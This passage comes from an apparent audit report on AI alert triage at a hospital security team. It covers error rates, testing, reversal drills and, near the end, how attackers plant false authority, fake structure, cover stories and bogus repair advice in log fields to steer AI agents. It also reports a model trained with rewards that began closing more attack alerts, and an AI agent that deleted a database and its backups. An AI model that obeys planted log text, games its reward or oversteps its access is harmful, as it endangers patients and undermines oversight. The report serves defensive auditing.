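Unfamiliar attacks caused a much larger loss. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 of the 26 attack types. Over the first three worlds, the pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of those types (88%), but only 14 of 81 attacks of the other ten types (17%). The language model made no difference to either figure, because the detectors had raised no alert on the missed attacks for it to judge. Eastmere's count of 10 attacks a day also leaves out such attacks, since it includes only those that raised an alert.

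Eastmere has no policy of this kind, and its agent has permission to close any alert, however serious.

### Figures from a working SOC and a testbed

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier that learns from the decisions of analysts at Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' networks. Sophos reports that over six months of live use, the classifier processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. To estimate that rate, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that the classifier would have closed.

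These figures come from the supplier. They count a missed attack as an alert that the classifier dismissed but an analyst would have investigated, so they exclude real attacks that analysts would also have dismissed. By this measure, the rate would just meet a limit of one missed attack a week at Eastmere. Most of the attacks behind the missed alerts also raised other alerts, which the classifier handled correctly. In the two exceptions, wrong labels from analysts had caused the classifier's errors.

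Language models did much worse in a test on recorded data. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of activity from a test network through a SIEM. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. They organised its work in five ways, from a single pass to repeated checking of its own answers, and it missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

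Many of the errors followed a search that found nothing. When the model worked step by step and none of its searches returned records, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own answer did not help. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

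Tsegai and colleagues then split the work between roles. One proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a judge requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for sending it to an analyst. With the same model, this design missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a large improvement, but they based the design on the model's earlier errors on the same alerts, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning.

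| Measurement | Data | What did the triage | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turcotte and colleagues | Live alerts from Sophos customers | Classifier | 1.36% of alerts that needed investigation |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Replayed test network | GPT-4.1, organised in five ways | 40–70% of attack alerts |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Same alerts | GPT-4.1 in separate roles | 3.1% of attack alerts |
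| Canale | Simulation | Gemini models alone | 31–44% of detected attacks |
| Canale | Simulation, fresh worlds | Gemini 4 behind a policy | 4 of 128 detected attacks |

The rows count different things, so they can't be used to rank the products. A test on Eastmere's own alerts would be more useful, and it should include a simple rule for comparison. *CT0* (2026) tested a model built for cyber security on 1.59 million alerts from test networks, letting it send a quarter of the alert groups for review. The model sent 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks, while a ranking based only on counts sent 42.4%. Random selection would have sent about 25%.

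### Testing the error rates at Eastmere

The auditor first mixes alerts from 200 confirmed attacks in the past year with harmless ones, and has Eastmere replay them through the current system with its actions switched off. The system must not see anything that analysts wrote later, including the agent's notes on earlier cases. Turcotte and colleagues similarly tested their classifier only on alerts later than those it had learned from. In a test on public data, they also delayed each analyst's label by up to 16 minutes, because a real system would have had to wait for it.

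For each attack, the auditor records whether at least one alert reached a person, and how long that took. The system loses an attack if it closes every alert for that attack. Counting only closed alerts could make the system look worse than it is. Gemini 4, for example, closed 109 alerts without losing an attack. The delay matters because an alert that reaches a person three hours after the system closed the first one may come too late to help.

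If the system catches 190 of the 200 attacks, its true catch rate is probably between 91% and 97%. The test fails if Eastmere can't replay its own incidents, or if the system misses more attacks than the limit Eastmere set beforehand.

Records of past incidents omit attacks that nobody noticed, and the incidents they include tend to resemble the cases engineers used to tune the system. The auditor therefore also needs attack types that were not used in tuning. She can ask for the dates of the last rule change and the last training run, then use types that Eastmere first saw after both. If there are too few, a security team can stage harmless versions of other unfamiliar attacks. She reports the catch rate for these types separately, and Eastmere's answer fails if it has only one combined figure for familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

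She should repeat this test after any retraining. In one experiment, Canale took a small model that had learned from past verdicts and trained it further with rewards. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending one to an analyst. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned half a point for sending one to an analyst. If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing the alert earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it on earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, a threshold few hospitals would knowingly accept.

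Before the extra training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts on attack types left out of its training. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% across six runs. Canale offers the reward as a possible but unproven explanation. A fivefold increase in the penalty for closing an attack had mixed results.

Sampling closed alerts shows what the system does in daily use, but when attacks are rare, a small sample gives almost no information about how many it misses. Suppose an independent analyst reviews 300 randomly chosen closed alerts from Eastmere and finds no attacks. The true share of attacks among closed alerts could still be 1%. With about 970 closures a day, that would mean nearly 10 missed attacks a day, almost every attack Eastmere gets. At the assumed rate of one missed attack every two days, the analyst would have to review about 5,800 closed alerts for a 95% chance of finding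 at least one.

A better sample concentrates on closures that are more likely to be wrong:

- alerts that the agent closed after its searches returned nothing;
- alerts that the classifier scored just below the closing threshold of 0.2;
- every category of alert, including the rare ones, as Sophos does;
- closed alerts about an account or computer that later turned up in a confirmed incident.

Because this sample deliberately over-represents risky closures, the auditor has to weight each group by its real size before estimating an overall rate. The reviewers should reach their verdicts without seeing the model's summary.

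Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a supplier's survey, suggests practice varies widely. Among its respondents, 57% had a person review every verdict before closure, 40% had senior analysts check a sample, and 19% relied on their vendor's accuracy figures. At Eastmere, relying only on the vendor's figures would be a failing answer.

To count wrongful containments, the auditor reuses the 90-day list of containments she requested for the oversight question. Someone who doesn't run the system judges whether each target was legitimate. The auditor then compares the list with help-desk tickets from staff who couldn't sign in, because Eastmere may have restored an account without recording that the system was wrong. She needs both the number of wrongful containments per day and their share of all containments. Even in Canale's simulated test of automatic response, where the right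 answers were known, 2 of 16 actions a day hit harmless targets. The result is a fail if outcomes are missing or the wrongful-containment rate is above Eastmere's limit.

### Whether stated confidence matches the hit rate

Eastmere's classifier gave the pharmacist's alert a score of 0.83, which an analyst could read as an 83% chance of an attack. It may only mean that the alert ranks above most others. The auditor can check by taking past alerts with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and finding what share were real attacks. If the share is far below 80%, the score is not calibrated, meaning it doesn't match how often the system is right. Eastmere could still use the score to rank alerts, but should stop presenting it as a probability.

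The same check applies to a language model's stated confidence. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The two hosted models in Canale's triage tests scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one of them scored no better than a forecaster who always says 50%.

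Canale's own small models gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, because every example in their training data had that value. A rule that allowed closures at 0.9 or above therefore blocked no closures. Such a model could pass a simple calibration check if it were right 90% of the time, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone find the 10% of answers that were wrong.

Because attacks are rare, a model at Eastmere that called every alert harmless with a confidence of 0.9 would miss every attack but still be right 99% of the time and appear slightly underconfident. The auditor should therefore list the model's confidence for each replayed attack it wrongly closed. If those values are as high as the values for harmless alerts, a confidence threshold can't separate the two. Eastmere would then need a rule based on something outside the model, such as the severity of the EDR record or the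 importance of the account.

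## Limiting and reversing the harm of a wrong recommendation

The harm from a wrongful closure or containment depends largely on how long it takes someone to notice the problem, trace it to the security AI, and undo the action. The auditor asks for all three times, because a one-click undo helps little if nobody notices the problem for two days.

### An intrusion behind a closed alert

Suppose a thief really does have the night pharmacist's password. At 02:15 on Tuesday, the agent closes the alert because its memory contains a note that the pharmacist signed in from abroad in August. At 02:20, the thief sets up a rule that forwards the pharmacist's email to an outside address and registers his own phone to confirm future sign-ins.

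On Wednesday evening he reaches a file server that the pharmacy shares with two wards. At 23:40 he runs a program there that collects stored passwords, and EDR raises an alert. Twelve minutes later the night analyst opens the alert, searches for the account's name and finds the one that the agent closed almost 46 hours earlier.

Analysts can reopen that alert in a second, but they need days to undo the intrusion. They have to disable the account, end its sessions, and remove the forwarding rule and the phone, since a new password alone might leave both in place. They also have to rebuild the workstation and the server and replace every password stored there, and they still can't get back the emails the thief copied.

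If the intruder had used only programs that staff use every day, there might have been no second alert, and the first sign could have been a ransom note. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a successful attack forces hospitals onto downtime procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs US$10 million. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit 50 hospitals in the UK's National Health Service. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that it led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and £92 million in lost revenue over four days. Most wrongful closures will cost far less, because most intruders don't get that far.

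A wrongly closed alert can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody outside the SOC sees it. Eastmere could automatically reopen a closed alert if there is risky activity on the same account within a day, such as email forwarding or the registration of a new phone. This rule would have reopened the pharmacist's alert five minutes after the agent closed it. The auditor can test the rule with a dummy account.

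For every confirmed intrusion in the past year, she also measures the time between the first wrongly closed alert and when a person first looked. She compares the longest delay with how long Eastmere keeps its logs. If EDR keeps detailed records for 7 days and the longest delay was 12 days, Eastmere had already lost the evidence of how that intruder got in.

### A medication server cut off at 03:11

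In the other error, a scheduled job copies the database of medication records to a backup at 03:10 on a Thursday. EDR records a program reading thousands of files, and the language model misclassifies this as theft. At 03:11 the agent isolates the server, which freezes the medication screens on every ward.

Nurses notice within a minute, but they see only a frozen screen. They ring the help desk, and at night those calls go to the analyst who looks after the network and the phones. He spends half an hour looking for a network fault. At 03:45 his colleague, who handles alerts, mentions that the agent isolated a server, and at 03:55 they release it. The medication program doesn't reconnect to its database until an engineer restarts it at 04:41, so the 44-minute isolation causes a 90-minute outage. Staff spend the rest of the night entering doses that nurses recorded on paper, and find that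 one patient received a painkiller twice.

Tracing the fault took longer than noticing it or releasing the server. The agent could shorten the tracing by posting every containment to the help desk's screen, with the machine's name and instructions for releasing it. The auditor tests this by isolating a spare computer and asking the help desk why that computer is offline.

### When one mistake reaches thousands of computers

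Faulty updates to two security products, in 2017 and 2024, are examples of the same error reaching many machines. One company distributed a bad detection rule and the other a bad configuration file. Neither was a language model's recommendation.

In April 2017, Webroot's antivirus software began quarantining legitimate Windows files as malware, which left Windows unable to use them. Webroot said the faulty rule spread for 13 minutes, according to iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware*, while PCWorld's *Webroot deletes Windows files and causes serious problems for users* says the wrong detections lasted two hours. PC Authority's *False positive putsch* reports that a kill switch stopped further harm but didn't restore the files already in quarantine.

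To restore the quarantined files, Webroot customers had to create an override rule for each one, then either wait up to 24 hours for each computer to fetch the rules or trigger the update by hand. One firm that ran the software for more than 3,000 client sites called this unworkable, and another told PCWorld that the fault had also hit most of its backup servers. Webroot warned customers not to uninstall the product or empty the quarantine, because either step would make the files unrecoverable. A recovery process can therefore be too slow, and customers can make recovery impossible while trying to fix the problem.

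CrowdStrike sells EDR software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, the company released a configuration file that crashed the computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the software to compare 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the software had never tried to read it. The new file made the software look for that value, and it read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike's pre-release checker had passed the file because it also assumed there would be 21 values. The company says this kind of file is separate from the AI in its product.

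CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but had released it without a staged rollout. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company trusted the checker and the success of earlier releases. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that the file affected 8.5 million devices.

At ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, the first reports of crashes came at 01:30 local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file. IT staff heard at 01:38, but the executive on call didn't hear until 03:40. Dennis and colleagues count 8,647 crashes that day across some 14,500 devices. A restart fixed most computers, but 729 devices needed hands-on repair. Typically, someone had to start the computer in a restricted mode, enter a disk-encryption key if required, and delete the file. In some places,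 nurses could still record medication because the hospitals had recently given clinical staff mobile phones, and many of these kept working.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to identify disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals on the day of the outage. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. The internet scans could detect that a service had stopped responding, but not whether staff had found a way around it.

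A brief search found no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI-driven security tool itself caused an outage. Such cases may exist, since a company that cuts off its own server has little reason to publicise it. A run of outages in late 2026 comes close, as US Senator Mark Warner attributes it to organisations hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found (Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*). Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Microsoft's own outage followed a network change that exposed a defect in an earlier fix, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. In this account, AI created the pressure to install fixes quickly but didn't choose or carry out the changes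 that failed.

### Controls on how far an error can spread

The most direct protection for the medication server is a protected-asset list, which names the computers and accounts that the agent may never act on by itself. The list belongs in the deterministic policy, outside the model. It should cover everything a clinical service needs, such as its database and the software account that connects to it, as well as the analysts' accounts. Attackers also want to reach these machines, so a request to contain one should go straight to a person. Such lists go out of date. Eastmere replaced its medication server in May, but the list still has the old server's name.

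A limit on actions per hour protects against many errors in quick succession, but not against a single wrong isolation. Eastmere's system raises about 29 flags a day, or 1.2 an hour. If they arrived at random, they would exceed a limit of five isolations an hour in about 14 hours a year. If a bad model update made the agent try to isolate everything and somebody stopped it within the hour, the limit would keep the number of isolated computers to five instead of perhaps all 6,000. The limit has to count computers rather than commands, because one command can isolate a whole group. It will also slow the response to a real attack that spreads quickly, so an analyst needs a way to raise it.

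Staged rollout means giving a new model, instruction or rule to a few computers first and waiting before giving it to more. CrowdStrike adopted this after the outage, and now also lets customers choose where and when they receive such updates. Staged rollout catches frequent errors much better than rare ones. On 5% of Eastmere's computers, the assumed error rates would produce one wrongful containment a day if nobody checked the flags, but only one missed attack every 40 days. A week's trial would therefore reveal little about missed attacks, so it can't replace testing the system on replayed past attacks.

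An automatic expiry lifts a block after a set time unless a person renews it. This suits blocked internet addresses, which often pass to new users. It is riskier for an isolated computer because an attacker may still be on it when the isolation ends, so an analyst should get a warning first. The timer should run outside the agent so that the block still expires if the agent stops.

Simulating an action before executing it means working out what it would break. At Eastmere, a map of which services use which servers would show that isolating this server stops medication records on every ward. The simulation could have the same weakness as CrowdStrike's checker if it relies on the same out-of-date inventory as the agent, because both would then miss the same servers.

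| Control | Test | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protected-asset list | Compare the list with everything each clinical service needs; mark a spare computer as protected and send the isolation command from the agent's account | A necessary server is missing; or the spare computer goes offline |
| Limit per hour | Try to isolate six spare computers within an hour, using two sessions | All six go offline; or the sixth request never reaches a person |
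| Staged rollout | For the last three changes, ask when each group of computers received them and what result would have stopped the rollout | A change reached every computer at once; or nobody had chosen a stopping point |
| Automatic expiry | Block a test address for ten minutes, then switch off the agent | The block stays in place |
| Simulation | Ask for the predicted effects of isolating the medication server, without isolating it | The prediction leaves out a ward that uses the server |

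### Reversal scripts and a trial run on a copy of the network

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that simulates containment actions before they are taken and prepares a way to undo them. A trained decision program chooses what to investigate, and a language model explains the result to an analyst. For every action it proposes, the system must also write a reversal script, a short program that an analyst can run with one click from the incident ticket to undo the action. Before any containment, a "response sandbox" tries the action on a simplified copy of the network and checks for knock-on failures, such as the loss of the only server that turns computer names into addresses.

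The published results cover detection and speed. On eight days of Los Alamos login records not used in training, 91% of the decision program's attack verdicts were right, and it found 87% of the labelled attack events. The median time from the first warning sign to a written recommendation was 6.3 seconds. The program chose only between four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, so its detection results don't measure whether it picks safe containment actions. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no test of the reversal scripts or the sandbox, and they mention rate limits without describing them.

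The scripts and the sandbox are therefore ideas for Eastmere to test, with no evidence yet that they work. A script written during an incident is also untested when an analyst needs it. Eastmere would probably do better to have one fixed undo procedure for each kind of action, so that engineers can rehearse it, and to record the target's settings before each action.

An agent might also repair its own mistakes. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes an agent that checks, after using a tool, whether it has caused a problem covered by a written rule. If so, it limits the damage, restores what it can, abandons the task and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Detection, repair and prevention each succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests on agents that wrote code, used computers or acted in physical or simulated settings. None of the tests used agents in a SOC. At Eastmere, the approach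 would work only for harm that the agent can detect, and a nurse's frozen screen may not appear in any record the agent reads.

### What remains after the undo

Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although reconnecting it may take one command. This makes sense for a medication server, because reconnecting it does not undo the harm from missed doses. The auditor therefore adds two columns to the authority register, one for how to undo each action and one for the effects that would remain.

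| Action | Undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Reopen it | The attacker's head start; logs deleted in the meantime |
| Isolate a computer | Release it | Programs that don't reconnect; late or repeated treatment |
| Disable an account | Enable it | Lost sessions; failed jobs, if the account belongs to software |
| Reset a password | Issue another | Programs that still use the old password |
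| Delete a detection rule | Restore a saved copy | Attacks that the rule would have caught |
| Quarantine an email | Release it | An urgent message that someone reads too late |

How reversible an action is depends on its target and how long it lasts. Isolating an unused office laptop for ten minutes may have no lasting effect, but losing access to medication records for ten minutes can affect a patient. Some actions also destroy evidence. Isolating a computer preserves what is in its memory, such as the programs an intruder is running, while shutting it down erases the memory. Rebuilding it also erases the disk, unless someone copies it first. Actions that can affect patients or destroy evidence still need a person's approval beforehand, even if the system has an undo function.

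The auditor also checks whether the agent could delete the backups needed to reverse its own actions. Alger (2026) reports in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* that an AI agent that was not a security tool deleted a company's live database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. If Eastmere keeps copies of its detection rules in the SIEM and the agent's account can delete those too, the agent could delete a rule along with the copy needed to restore it.

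### The rollback drill

A rollback drill tests whether Eastmere can reverse an action in practice, and how long that takes. The auditor runs it with the agreement of Eastmere's management, on test assets only:

1. She chooses the action that the agent uses most, the one with the largest blast radius, and any that Eastmere has never had to undo.
2. Engineers prepare the targets: a spare computer with a ward machine's settings, a copy of the medication program with made-up patients, a dummy staff account, and a dummy software account that runs a job every hour.
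3. They record what works beforehand, including connections, scheduled jobs and group memberships.
4. An administrator sends each action from the agent's account during a night shift, without telling the analysts when.
5. The auditor notes when the action takes effect, when someone notices, when someone traces it to the agent, when someone gives the undo command, and when the target works normally again.
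6. Engineers repeat their checks straight after the undo and again the next day.

Eastmere's log shows the actions against the spare computer and the software account as successfully reversed. The computer comes back 40 seconds after the undo command, but the medication program needs a restart and is out of use for another 38 minutes. The account works again at once, but its hourly job doesn't run because the scheduler stopped running it after three failures, and nobody notices until the engineers check the next day.

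The people doing the reversal should use accounts that the agent can't disable, and the drill should include a night when the usual administrator is away. The auditor also asks where Eastmere keeps its disk-encryption keys. If they are on a server that the agent can isolate, staff could lose access to them when they need them.

She then repeats the drill with 20 computers at once, because a method that works for one may not work for hundreds. ECU Health had to repair 729 devices by hand, equal to about 8% of its crashes. If the same share of Eastmere's 6,000 computers each needed a fifteen-minute visit, the work would take about 126 hours. Isolation leaves a computer running, so the share needing a visit would probably be lower, but Eastmere won't know until it runs the drill.

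The drill fails if any action in the register has neither an undo nor an approval gate, or if recovery takes longer than the limit the wards agreed beforehand. It also fails if Eastmere's records show something as restored when it is still broken.

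## How attackers can steer the system

The wrongful closures and containments described so far were accidental. An attacker can also cause them on purpose, because he writes part of what the model reads.

Security logs record what outsiders do to Eastmere's computers, and often include text the outsiders typed. If someone tries to sign in with an invented username or requests a page that doesn't exist on the hospital's website, the log keeps the username or address he entered. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists six kinds of log field that an outsider can fill this way, without a password or any access to the logging system. Prompt injection through a web page works only if the victim's model opens that page, whereas the log records an attacker's traffic automatically. One request can therefore carry both the attack and a message to the model that will assess it.

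Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, call the result a "confused deputy", the usual name in computer security for a program that misuses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. An outsider can't disable an account at Eastmere but can write to the agent, which can disable one.

| Route | What the attacker does | Likely result at Eastmere |
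|---|---|---|
| False authority or fake structure | Writes log text that claims to come from an analyst, or that imitates the end of the evidence | Wrongful closure; a misleading summary |
| Cover story | Gives his activity an innocent explanation in fields he controls | Wrongful closure |
| False repair advice | Causes errors whose log entries contain a plausible but harmful fix | The agent recommends or makes the change |
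| Small changes | Alters a program or his own behaviour until a classifier's score falls | Automatic closure |
| Corrupted learning | Gets bad examples into analysts' verdicts, exception lists, notes or threat feeds | Repeated wrongful closures |
| Provocation | Makes a legitimate account, computer or address look hostile | Wrongful containment |

### False authority and fake structure

Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial logs of attacks and added a short text to each, in a randomly chosen field that an attacker could fill. They used four kinds of text. The first was a plain order to ignore earlier instructions. The second was written to seem authoritative, for example as a note from the SOC's own staff. The third imitated the formatting that marks the end of a log, followed by a forged verdict. The fourth was an order disguised as encoded data.

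The model was gpt-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model. It had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response, under four levels of defence:

- no defence;
- labels around every field, with an instruction that the contents are untrusted data;
- the same labels, plus a filter that blanks out suspicious phrases;
- the same labels, plus a fixed set of permitted answers.

That makes 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious logs. In classification, plain orders never caused the model to label an attack harmless. Orders disguised as encoded data failed on every task. The other two kinds often worked.

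| Task | False authority, no defence | False authority, fixed answers | Fake structure, no defence | Fake structure, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the log | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise it | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

Summarizing was the task most vulnerable to manipulation. Fake structure succeeded in 96% of summaries, but they rarely described the attack as benign. Instead, they left it out, played it down or stated that no action was needed. A monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these summaries.

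Adding defences didn't always help. In classification, labels alone cut the success rate of false authority from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed answers raised it to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restriction comes too late, after the model has read the false claim, and that having fewer possible answers makes the model more likely to classify doubtful cases as "harmless". They didn't test this explanation separately.

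Averaged over all tasks and texts, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% under the strongest defence. These averages probably make the defences look better than they are, because half of the texts hardly ever worked and a sensible attacker wouldn't use them. Counting only false authority and fake structure, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%.

The test used synthetic logs and only one model, which had no tools. Results for one model also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulated analyst from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that plain orders would hide 92% of attacks in classification without defences, but the real figure was zero. If Eastmere's supplier demonstrates that its product ignores plain orders, the auditor learns only that it resists the attack that was easiest to resist in this test.

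Karanjai and colleagues reported much higher figures in their paper for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. Each planted text was designed to hide activity, create false alarms, leak information or take over the model's output. On average, 83.4% of attacks succeeded, rising to 88.2% against the weakest model.

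They also split a message across several log entries, so a filter that checked one entry at a time never processed the whole message. The model read the entries together, and the attack worked 76.4% of the time.

Filtering the input, hardening the instructions and checking the output together cut the success rate of attacks by about 90%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. If each try were independent, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Tries on the same system are probably not independent, since a text that fails once may well keep failing, but the attacker can also change the text.

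### Cover stories, and an attacker who retries

Canale tested fixed texts and an attacker who retried in his simulated organisation. He first ran the same alerts with and without fixed, instruction-like texts in the fields an attacker could write to. The texts almost never worked. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, the smaller of his two Google models, closed one case because of the text, and Gemini 4 closed none.

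He then had another language model play the attacker. It could write only what a real intruder would control, such as the location and command line of the intruder's own program, or the reason given in an access request. The only feedback it got after each attempt was whether the alert had closed, and it could then try a different text.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the attacker could target | 46 | 28 |
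| Closed with no attacker text at all | 19 | 4 |
| Share of the rest closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share of the rest closed after all attempts | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |
| Same, with Canale's simple closing rule | 30% | 8% |

The successful texts described the activity as an approved emergency repair or a routine health check, or quoted a ticket number to justify it. They didn't order the model to do anything.

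Canale's models already had an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. That instruction is meant to stop a model from following commands in a log, but a cover story contains no commands. It gives a false reason, which the model is supposed to use as evidence. For example, the thief with the pharmacist's password might name his laptop to look like one of the pharmacy's loan machines. Better separation between data and instructions wouldn't prevent this deception, because the name is data.

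Human analysts fall for cover stories too, but they can ring the pharmacist to check. A model also needs a way to check, using a source that the attacker can't write to. If a log entry mentions a repair ticket, the system could look up whether the ticket exists, who opened it and whether it covers that computer. This check fails if outsiders can open tickets by email, as they can at Eastmere.

Attackers can steer a system with false data that contains no words. *HunterAgent* (2026) tested a system that reconstructs an intruder's path from traces left on computers. An attacker who knew the system's design forged network connection records equal to 5% of a machine's daily total. The share of reconstructed links that were correct fell from 90.4% to 81.7%, while the share of real links found hardly changed. Suppressing 10% of program-start records hid more of the real path, reducing the share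 of real links found from 81.5% to 76.9%.

It's unclear how well a real intruder could copy Canale's retrying attacker, because nobody tells him the verdict and each failed try puts another alert in front of an analyst. If the stolen account still works half an hour later, he can guess that the alert has probably closed or is waiting in a queue. The 56% still depends on better feedback than most intruders would get. The 17% against Gemini 4 doesn't depend on feedback, since all of it came at the first attempt.

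Canale also tested this attacker against his complete design, in which fixed rules limit what the model may close. With four rounds of feedback, the attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven cases are very few, and a method that worked a third of the time would still fail all seven in about one of every 17 such tests. The attacker was also a small model with a limited budget, so a stronger one might do better.

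### False explanations that end in harmful repairs

An agent that fixes things gives the attacker more to aim for than a closed alert. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, also for the 2026 USENIX conference, attacked agents that look after ordinary computer systems by reading logs, working out why something broke and recommending or making a repair. The attacker has no account and no inside knowledge. The attack has four steps:

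1. He scans the target's public website to learn what software it runs.
2. He sends requests that are bound to fail, containing a wrong but plausible explanation of the failure and a suggested fix. The application writes the failed requests into its logs.
3. He sends enough failing requests to set off an alert. In the tests, this took more than 100 errors within a minute.
4. The alert starts the agent, which reads the logs and finds a ready-made explanation there.

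The suggested fixes were to install software from a source the attacker controls, go back to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. The attacker's tool sent 120 requests to one test application, and 29 records containing the attacker's text ended up in the monitoring data.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials across three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes. The agent produced the attacker's fix in 90% of trials. They also tried ten standard prompt injections on the setup that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of those trials. Orders also failed in Canale's tests, while explanations worked.

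The agents made the false explanations more convincing. In one example, the agent added the web server's exact version, a true detail the attacker hadn't supplied. An analyst asked to approve that repair would have seen what looked like a diagnosis based on Eastmere's own systems.

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that uses tracer words, like the auditor's, to find the fields that outsiders can fill. It replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "username 12", before the agent reads them. Every attack they repeated against this defence failed. An IT-operations agent loses little useful information this way, because the cause of a fault rarely lies in what a visitor typed, but in a SOC that text is often the evidence. Eastmere's model can't assess a suspicious attachment very well without the file name, so Eastmere would have to mask selectively, and attackers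 could still put a cover story in whatever remains visible.

Pasquini and colleagues first released their paper in August 2025, and the models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4.1, the newer model, but they still worked in 82% of trials with the more elaborate agent design.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight more recent models in April 2026. The agents read cloud logs to find and repair faults, and the logs contained commands planted by an attacker. Shah ran each of 32 planted texts five times on every model, and also gave the models ten harmless logs for comparison. Five of the eight models are shown below.

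| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The two Claude models were the newest in the table and much harder to steer than the others. Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command (0%), but in about a fifth of trials it ran some other dangerous command. It never did this on harmless logs, so the planted text apparently still changed what it did. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs with planted text, so much of its 15.6% may have nothing to do with the attacker.

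Sonnet 4.6 recognised the planted text as an attack in 72% of trials, so recognising an attack and behaving safely afterwards are different abilities. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but ran the rest, which changed a live setting.

Disguise helped the attacker here too. GPT-4o refused an obvious override in all five trials but obeyed all five times when the text cited an invented procedure number. Microsoft's commercial filter for prompt injection caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, though both caught the same texts when Shah presented them outside a log. Telling the agents to report their findings without repairing anything cut the rate at which they ran the exact planted command to under 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran it in 30% of trials.

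Shah didn't test an attacker who rewrites the planted text after it fails. His agents were debugging software, so they may have been more likely than a SOC agent to follow repair advice. His results and Canale's for Gemini 4 suggest that models from 2026 resist planted text far better than older ones, but that a good cover story still sometimes works.

Attackers can steer AI systems more easily when one system passes its conclusions to another. SC Media describes an attack that researchers at Tenet demonstrated on commercial products. The attacker plants a false error report in Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Sentry's AI tool analyses the error and returns the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding. Cursor, a coding agent, treats the finding as reliable and runs a malicious package. At Eastmere, the agent's notes on earlier cases create a similar chain.

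### Small changes that lower a classifier's score

An attacker doesn't have to manipulate a language model if he can push his classifier score below 0.2, Eastmere's threshold for automatic closure. He may be able to lower the score by changing details that don't affect his attack.

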